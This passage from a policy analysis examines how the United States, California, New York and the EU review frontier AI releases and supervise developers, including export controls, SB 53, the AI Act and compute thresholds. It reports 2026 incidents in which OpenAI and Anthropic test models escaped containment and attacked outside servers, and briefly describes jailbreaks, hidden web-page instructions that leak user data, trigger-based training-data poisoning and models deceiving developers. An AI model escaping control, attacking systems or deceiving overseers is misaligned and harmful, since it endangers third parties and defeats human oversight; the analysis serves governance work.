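The role of allied governments was also unclear. When the window was still 90 days, people in the industry were asking whether giving the American government first access would stop developers from sharing a model with allies that wanted to run their own safety tests. The final order gives American agencies access before all "other trusted partners". If those partners include the British institute, which had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, the institute could have to wait up to a month for each covered model. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a partner.

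### Can export law control the use of a model?

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. It can also apply inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

Lutnick's 12 June letter was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company, privately and immediately. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never before used one to control access to an AI model. Kessler told Congress that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

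Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a provision of a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that applies when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but it knows of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. The directive also covered people with no ties to foreign intelligence, and one of the first to challenge it in court was Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada.

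A more basic problem is that using a model over the internet may not export anything, because the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department lacked the power it later used against Anthropic.

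Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the government's authority plausible. The regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and an AI model's answers might qualify if they explained how to carry out a cyberattack. But most answers contain no such information. To justify cutting off all foreign users on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter placed the licence requirement on the models themselves, not on particular answers, and identified no controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

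The government could also point to distillation, in which a foreign laboratory asks a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained of this practice. If enough questions can extract a model's abilities, access to the model resembles a slow transfer of technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. With enough work, an engineer can reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs. The mere possibility of laborious copying therefore does not seem to be enough to bring access under the rule.

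A control on the weights would be easier to justify, because the weights are the technology. But instead of reaching its intended target, it would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein notes that the company might have needed some of them to fix the problem.

No court had settled any of this when Lutnick withdrew the controls. The withdrawal may leave Legion LegalTech with nothing for a judge to set aside. If so, the Commerce Department could send a similar letter to another developer, still without knowing whether it was lawful. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly alternative, in which the department would identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control that applied to every developer's models.

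### How voluntary is voluntary?

The administration maintains that it has not created a licensing system. Developers may decline to join the framework, and the order states that it does not require permission. OpenAI described its limited release as voluntary. In the administration's view, the Anthropic directive was a separate response to an urgent danger. A Commerce Department spokesman took credit for how quickly the government dealt with that danger.

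Critics see the framework and the directive as parts of one system. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from old legal powers. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on entity-based regulation, described an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules or firm limits on the state. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it could be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

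Their best evidence comes from Kessler. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. A developer deciding whether to submit a model has to consider that, and it also knows that the last such letter came on a Friday evening and shut down a product that, by Anthropic's account, reached hundreds of millions of people.

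"Licensing" accurately describes only part of the American release reviews. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic legally needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its models. For other developers, the arrangement is closer to a power to block releases than to compulsory approval, except that officials have no deadline for objecting and can act after a release.

The power also has limits that a licensing statute would probably avoid. Export controls reach only foreign persons, so Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to verify its users' citizenship. A developer that builds a system for verifying citizenship would be less affected by a future letter. The rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so they would work poorly against an open-weight model after its release.

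Developers therefore face a process that is legally weaker than an approval requirement but in some ways harsher in practice, because they have no published standard to meet and no set way to appeal. The lack of a standard matters particularly for Anthropic because of its history with the administration. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive.

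This history makes it reasonable to suspect punishment, but does not prove it. Two weeks later, the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, though this was a request, not an order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who thought Anthropic had brought the controls on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Without a published standard, neither officials nor Anthropic can easily show whether the administration treated the two companies alike.

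In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported the government having a power to block, provided that Congress set up a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Several members of Congress also objected to the method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that policy was being made through private letters to individual companies, and Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier models, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

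### The Clayton task force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members too. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the task force would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations. That group is much wider than the companies that heard about the framework in August.

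The task force had started its 120-day period of work by 16 October, so that period ends in February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

As of December 2026, release review in the United States is still based on the June order and the voluntary framework. The order does not require the government or a developer to disclose that a review has happened, so for later models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the public depends on what the companies and officials choose to reveal. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group suing for the framework's text, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that the government applies the framework afresh to each new frontier model. It makes this allegation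 only "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for a claim they cannot yet prove.

The demand for incident reports goes beyond the order's section on frontier models. In July, OpenAI models still in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review that begins up to 30 days before a planned release might never have covered these models. A government needs to know what is happening inside the company to learn of such an incident early.

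## What overseeing the developer involves

The danger in the Hugging Face incident came from both what OpenAI's models could do and how the company ran its tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued for developer oversight a year earlier, on three grounds: much of the risk from frontier AI lies in the practices of the companies that build it, AI products change faster than those companies do, and the safety of a product depends on what its developer keeps doing after release. They conclude that a law on frontier AI should apply to the large developers and address their activities as a whole, with rules about particular models playing a smaller part.

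### Risk in the company's practices

Some dangers, including the theft of a developer's research, have little to do with any model's properties. A developer might also hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things. Officials who examined the company's models would find nothing wrong with them.

Other dangers come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable AI agent that has no secret knowledge about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Each might look acceptable alone, but together they could be dangerous. Failures can also spread inside a company. If an insider has corrupted the process for detecting bad behaviour in models, neither the company nor a government that relies on its later test results can trust them.

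These examples are hypothetical. They show that some risk lies outside the models, but not how much. The summer's incidents are better evidence, but they are also evidence of risk from the models themselves, since a less capable model probably could not have broken out of even a badly designed test. The premise is therefore a stronger reason to add duties on companies than to drop tests of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say that rules about models still have a role.

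### How fast companies change

Unlike drug development, which is slow and uses methods that barely change from year to year, frontier AI moves quickly and its methods keep changing. But Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the group of companies at the frontier to change much more slowly than their models. They counted only five to ten such firms in the United States. A supervisor who has learned how one of them tests its models, and which managers make the decisions, can use that knowledge again when the next model arrives a few months later.

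This continuity also matters because much about the risks is still unknown. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main job of regulation, at least for now, may be to help officials and the public find out how serious the dangers are. Someone who follows a company through several generations of models might notice a worrying tendency growing before it becomes dangerous.

However, a developer can remain the same company and still rewrite its testing policy or break up a safety team in a day. The stability of companies' identities is a good reason to place legal duties on them, but a supervisor who visited once a year could not assume that little had changed in between.

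### Does the comparison with banks hold?

Attacks on a widely used AI system keep changing. Attackers can try jailbreaks, hide instructions on a web page to trick an AI agent into revealing its user's private information, or plant malicious text in training data so that the model malfunctions when a later event triggers it. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", because a developer has to keep monitoring and repairing its system.

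Anthropic's changes to Fable 5 support the case for overseeing developers. In June 2026, the company added a new classifier that changed what attackers could get from the model, which was already on the market. The company could just as easily have weakened the model's safeguards.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies because of this need for constant upkeep. But both industries need regulation of companies as well as products, in different proportions. Drug regulation covers companies too. The FDA inspects factories, because contamination can ruin a drug that passed its trials, and companies must report side effects after approval. Banking law also regulates products, and Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge its consumer protection rules for particular financial products.

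The comparison with banks works better as a reason to supervise AI developers than as a prediction of how well supervision would go. Bank supervisors can measure a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses, and compare it with that of thousands of other banks. Nobody has an equivalent measure of an AI developer's safety, and there are few developers to compare. When a bank fails, the authorities can close it over a weekend and repay insured depositors, but they could not retrieve a stolen model. Even with these advantages, bank supervisors miss problems or act too late, as when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

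### From disclosure to resident inspectors

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties, from simple disclosure to the kind of control that governments exercise over nuclear power. They do not recommend a particular set, and say they might disagree with each other about the details. A supervisor's daily work would depend on which duties the law imposes.

| Duty | What the company must do | What a supervisor would look at |
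|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report on its training, safety testing, internal use of models and protection against insiders | Whether the reports are punctual and complete, and whether they agree with other evidence |
| Written safety framework | State which dangers it tests for and how it will respond to them | Whether it ran the tests it promised and acted on the results |
| Chief risk officer | Appoint an executive who reports directly to the board | Board minutes, the officer's budget and staff, and any decisions that went against the officer's advice |
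| Outside audits | Bring in independent auditors for its riskiest decisions | The auditors' access, fees and working papers, and what the company did about their findings |
| Resident inspectors | Give officials permanent access to its premises and systems | Training runs, records of internal use and security controls, while the work is going on |

Disclosure is the mildest of these duties, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think some meaningful disclosure is justified. They suggest, for example, that a developer publish documents describing how its models should behave, and make sure that an up-to-date document covers every publicly available system. The company could write one document for all its models or several, so no one would have to define what counts as a new model. Supervisors could then check a system's behaviour against its document. But if they received only the company's reports, they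 would struggle to tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

A safety framework gives overseers a firmer basis for judging a company, because they can hold it to its own promises. A chief risk officer would make one person responsible for keeping those promises. It matters that the officer reports directly to the board, because the officer may need to object to a launch that the chief executive wants.

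The law has to specify which decisions are risky enough to require an audit. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing this on the developer's own risk policies, or perhaps those of its competitors. Using competitors' policies would make it harder for a company to avoid audits by classifying almost nothing as risky.

Nuclear plants need a licence for each site, security clearances for staff and formal training for operators, and they face continuous inspection. The American regulator stations its own inspectors at power plants. An inspector with similar access to an AI company could ask, before a test began, whether the models had any route to the internet. But a nuclear inspector can check known equipment against a detailed licence, while an AI inspector would have no comparable description of a safe training run and would often have to rely on the company's engineers to explain what was on the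 screen.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines disclosure with a compulsory safety framework. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, places most of its duties on companies that have trained a very large model and have annual revenue above $500 million. It deals with catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

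Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the danger that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

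Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. This gives a government regular information about models that no customer has seen, which the American executive order does not do. But the company carries out the assessment and writes the summary, and the statute gives the office no express power to test the models itself.

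Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it under this law only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count.

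Under the law, the company's own staff are another source of information. A developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who raised the concern monthly updates. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. However, these protections cover only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

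SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, before or when they release it. A large developer's report must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the report that many developers already publish with a model, can satisfy this requirement. The company's framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so California leaves much of the definition of a new model to the developer.

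A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a smaller share for a bigger company. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on safety incidents, and the Attorney General must publish one on what employees have disclosed.

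An earlier version of the bill required independent audits starting in 2030, which would have given officials a check on the companies' own accounts. Legislators dropped this requirement, among other changes, to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody had to comply with it in 2026. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, which says the act was signed in March 2026, reports that New York's and California's laws both require disclosure of frontier models' capabilities, but that neither lets regulators halt a deployment or requires substantive safeguards. This slightly understates California's law, which legally requires a company to apply any safeguard it promises in its framework, although the state does not decide what the company must promise.

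### The European Union's mixture

The EU's AI Act starts from the model. It imposes extra duties on the provider of any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which means, roughly, one powerful enough to cause serious harm across the European market. The company has to tell the Commission that it has such a model, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Article 55* then requires it to do four things:

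- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure behind it against cyberattack.

The evaluation concerns a particular model, but the provider's other duties also cover how the company operates. Securing data centres and responding to incidents require ongoing work beyond testing a model.

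The article is short and general, so much of the practical detail is in a code of practice. Until the EU adopts a formal standard, a company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. If it rejects the code, it must find another way to show the Commission that it complies.

Under the code's safety chapter, a company prepares two main documents. One is a framework that sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks across its models. The other is a report on each model, which it gives to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. The framework is part of overseeing the developer, while the report resembles the notification that some release reviews require, since the company doesn't have to wait for consent. Officials need the framework to judge whether a model's results are acceptable under the company's policy, and they need the report to see whether that policy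 has any effect when applied to a model.

California also pairs a framework with a report on each model. The larger difference between California and the EU is in what officials can do when they doubt what a company has told them. The European Commission's powers to request information and evaluate models have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for the weights, the source code and the systems that run the model, with every level of access that the company gives its own employees. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing.

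Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can then ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the company offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding. Fines under *Article 101* go up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So even a company that had just reached California's revenue threshold could face a European fine many times California's maximum for one violation.

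### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's escapes were the Commission's first major test of these powers. OpenAI made its disclosure about Hugging Face, and Anthropic revealed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

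Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name them. She said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. These questions concern how a company works, so a supervisor could ask them even when no release was planned.

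By early December the inquiry had not become a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not establish that either company had broken the law. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond.

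The companies may have a good defence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's power here argue that both incidents fall outside the law because they happened during testing.

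The Commission could reply that Article 55 mentions risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, which would make little sense if development were always exempt. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument would be easier to make about a model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, or that the company released later, than about one the company never released.

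The difficulty comes from a law that applies only to models on the market. A law that covered the developer directly could require it to contain every model it tests, including models it never sells. California's law comes closer to this because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, regardless of whether it is for sale.

### Will supervisors stay independent?

Supervisors who deal with the same few companies for years may come to see things as the companies do. Economists call this regulatory capture. It can happen without bribery, because officials depend on the companies for information, may hope to work for them one day, and might hesitate to embarrass people they will meet again. Developer oversight is particularly exposed to it because the relationship is ongoing, although officials who review models before release would also see the same developers every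 few months.

Conflict-of-interest rules help a little. When the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with the developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. It can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) also announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission says most of them work in academia, and that they held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. According to Springlex's copy of part of the Act, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), a properly supported request from the panel can lead the Commission to demand information from a company. People outside the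 AI Office can therefore prompt it to act when it seems too trusting.

California's whistleblower rules give officials a source of information that a company's managers do not control. Several governments are also watching the same companies, so a developer that won over one supervisor would still have to answer to the others.

None of this makes up for a lack of staff. Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Forty people following the world's leading developers will often have to accept a company's explanation because they have no time to check it. This dependence seems more likely than corruption to lead to capture, and better funding would do more to reduce it than stricter ethics rules.

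Close supervision also carries the opposite risk, that an official with permanent access to a developer's systems could serve a government that wants to control the company for political reasons. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the danger of authoritarian capture should help determine how intensive regulation becomes. The administration's dispute with Anthropic gives American developers an obvious reason to worry about it.

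### Paperwork in place of safety

Another objection is that companies will produce excellent documents and carry on as before. Under SB 53, the state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that makes vague promises runs less legal risk than one that makes precise ones. Just Security observes that neither the EU's AI Act nor its accompanying guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction, so companies largely decide for themselves what is safe enough.

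Publishing the frameworks puts some pressure on companies, since customers and journalists can compare them. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This may not stop companies from making vague promises, since those aren't necessarily false.

A better answer is for supervisors to check the work themselves. The Commission can test a model with the same access as the company's own engineers and compare its findings with the company's report. If the two differ, the report becomes evidence against the company. SB 53 gives officials no similar power, and the legislature removed the audits that might have partly replaced it. The objection is therefore much stronger against California's law than against the EU's, provided the Commission uses its power often enough for companies to expect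 it.

A legislature could also write the duties as principles. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development in Britain. Regulators of this kind set broad aims and judge whether a company has met them, so completing the right forms is not enough. Companies may therefore not know in advance what the regulator will accept. The regulator would also need enough expertise to defend its judgements, which again raises the problem of staffing.

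### Stopping one dangerous release

In April 2026, after Anthropic held back Mythos, Just Security complained mainly that the decision had been Anthropic's alone. No regulator could have stopped the company from selling the model to everyone. A supervisor that knows a company thoroughly is of little use unless it can also stop the company from making a terrible mistake.

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, then releases one anyway. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The act expressly allows injunctions to protect whistleblowers but has no similar provision for blocking a release. A company that expected to earn far more than $1 million from the model might decide to release it and pay the penalty.

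The rules in Europe have changed since Just Security wrote. The Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal, and the implementing regulation of July 2026 also lets it act urgently, before opening formal proceedings. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. This is close to a power to block a release, in a system that otherwise relies on continuing supervision.

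The Commission can use this power only if it has at least preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act, so danger alone is not enough. A company with a dangerous model has probably failed in its duty to reduce systemic risk, but as long as the law does not say how much reduction is sufficient, the company can argue that it did what was required. The order would also apply only to the European market. If the company published the model's weights in the United States, Europeans could find copies online within hours.

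Officials also have to learn about the danger in time. The code's report on each model helps, but it may reach them shortly before the release. A supervisor that had followed the model through training would have longer to decide. Developer oversight can therefore make a blocking power more useful, although it cannot replace one. A Just Security proposal would also let American regulators pause a release when a model could cause severe harm. The regulator would test the model before release but would not oversee the company's training or research. That would deal with a reckless launch, but it would not have prevented the escapes of summer 2026, which happened during testing.

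## Deciding which models or companies are covered

A power to stop a release applies only to models that the law covers. Legislators and researchers have proposed four main triggers for coverage: the computation used to train a model, the model's abilities, the developer's spending and the developer's revenue. Each would cover different models or companies, and a law can combine them.

### Counting operations

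Legislators have relied most on training compute to decide which models to cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ individual arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. California's SB 53 covers only models above 10²⁶, ten times as many. The reasoning, as Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, was that developers could roughly predict a model's performance from the data and computing power they put into pretraining, so a regulator could too.

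For a standard language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to correct the model.

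Suppose two developers each train a model on 10 trillion tokens, one with 300 billion parameters and the other with 100 billion:

- 6 × 300 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations
- 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

If both models are on sale in Europe, the EU presumes that the larger one poses systemic risk. SB 53 does not apply to it, because its training compute is less than a fifth of California's threshold. A model trained on the same amount of text would need about 1.7 trillion parameters to reach that threshold. The smaller model is below both thresholds. The EU would still treat it as an ordinary general-purpose model, because the Commission's guideline for that category is 10²³ operations, but its developer would have only lighter duties, such as documentation.

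A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the European threshold in about 23 days, and 100,000 would reach California's in the same time.

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a developer can do this calculation before training starts. The Commission expects developers to make the estimate then, allows a 30 percent margin of error, and requires notification within two weeks of a developer learning that its model will exceed the threshold.

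There are no reliable public figures for the training compute of the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. These models almost certainly exceed the European threshold, since Caputo reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, already did. In September 2024 the Institute for Law & AI put the most capable models of the time at no more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Doubling that amount would reach California's threshold, which the leading companies have probably passed since then.

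### Why the measure is slipping

OpenAI's o1-mini showed the weakness of compute thresholds in September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 and the smaller o1-mini to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding, and coding ability matters for cyberattacks. They cite Microsoft research that estimated an early version of o1 at about 300 billion parameters and o1-mini at about 100 billion, though they warn that the figures could be mistaken. The calculation above uses these sizes and assumes 10 trillion tokens. If that assumption is roughly right, o1-mini's pretraining would have been below both thresholds.

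SB 53 counts the computation used for reinforcement learning toward a model's total, and so does the Commission, which includes nearly all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. But if post-training had taken 20 percent of o1-mini's total, including it would raise the estimate only from 6 × 10²⁴ to 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The main problem is that an operation used for reinforcement learning can add more ability than one used for pretraining, so the total becomes a less reliable guide to which models are most capable.

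Neither threshold counts the computation a model uses to answer questions after release. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, claimed in 2024 that letting a model like o1 think longer was like making the underlying methods 100,000 times more efficient. Even if the true gain is far smaller, a customer with enough money could get better performance from a model than its training compute would suggest.

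Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, makes it harder to decide which computation to count. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100. It does not count the computation used to generate publicly accessible examples, or to train a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer distils into a smaller one. A developer could therefore use 10²⁶ operations to train a parent model, keep it for research, and sell a capable smaller model that stays below the European threshold. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data.

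Developers can also divide a task among dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel. Each might be far below the threshold, so a law that assesses models one at a time would miss what they can do together. Ball and Ramakrishnan add a more distant problem. If a covered model invents a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a powerful model cheaply, legislators would have to decide whether the law covers the new model.

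Compute thresholds can also catch too many models. As chips improve and computation gets cheaper, more developers can cross a fixed threshold with models far from the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold in the following months. The lower threshold of 10²³ already covered at least 201 models in the summer of 2025, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI cited in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

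### Using abilities as the trigger

A law could cover models based directly on what they can do. The Institute for Law & AI describes training compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that a rule based on a proxy for a proxy can easily stop serving its original purpose. A capability trigger removes one of the two proxies. It would cover a small model like o1-mini if the model had the specified dangerous ability, and leave out a large but harmless one. Executive Order 14409 uses such a trigger, with a classified threshold for hacking ability.

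However, capabilities are much harder to measure than computation, and test results usually come too late to govern the training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that legislators could agree on which capabilities and tendencies to list. In 2025, for example, researchers disagreed about whether experiments in which models deceived their developers reliably indicated how models would behave in ordinary use.

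A capability trigger can also discourage developers from looking for danger. Suppose a law covers any company that finds that its model can help people make biological weapons. A company that pays biologists to test its model for a month might find this capability and take on new legal duties, while a rival that runs only a short test could honestly report that it had found nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public depends heavily on developers to find out what their models can do.

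A legislature could reduce the problem by making thorough tests compulsory, or by having officials run them. But it would need another trigger, such as training compute or company size, to choose which models to test, because testing every model would be impractical. Under the American order, a developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies, but a developer that prefers not to know is not required to ask.

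Ball and Ramakrishnan do not rule out capability triggers entirely. They think a rule for models that clearly show certain highly dangerous abilities might be reasonable, if legislators write it cautiously.

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how much the wording of a combined trigger matters. An early version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. The performance test widened the bill's coverage because a model had to meet only one of the two criteria. After companies objected, legislators replaced that test with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Models had to meet this minimum in addition to the compute threshold, so it would have narrowed coverage as computation became cheaper.

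A law could instead cover models that regulators do not yet understand. The Institute for Law & AI compares this with the American law on toxic chemicals, which treats any substance missing from an official list as new and requires its manufacturer to get a licence. The law would stop covering models as officials became familiar with them. But officials would have to decide when they knew enough about a model, and whether a changed version of a familiar model counted as unfamiliar.

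### When does a changed model become a new one?

A law that treated every small change as a new model would make developers file too many reports, but one that recognised only models built from scratch would let a developer greatly increase a model's abilities without another examination. The Commission avoids having to decide which of a developer's own changes create a new model. It considers them all part of a single lifecycle that begins with the large pretraining run. The developer must assess systemic risk throughout that lifecycle, including after a major upgrade. Computing operations are also added up over the lifecycle, so a model below the threshold at release can cross it later.

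The guidelines also cover some models that a company does not release. They treat a model as on the European market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. An unreleased model that runs part of a developer's commercial service might qualify, but one that escapes from a purely experimental test probably would not.

Under the Commission's rough rule, a company that changes another company's model takes on a developer's duties if the changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the 300-billion-parameter model above, that threshold would be 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the model is in the systemic-risk class, the Commission uses a third of 10²⁵ operations instead.

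The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough to qualify, but smaller ones can still be dangerous. Fine-tuning the 300-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the number used in the original training. That might be enough for a company to weaken the model's safeguards or teach it a narrow, harmful skill. The guidelines call the one-third rule "indicative", so the Commission could treat a smaller change as significant, but it would first have to learn about the change.

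California's law has a similar gap. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on a model. A company that slightly alters someone else's very large model therefore appears to be outside the law, even if the change makes the model dangerous.

### What a company spends or earns

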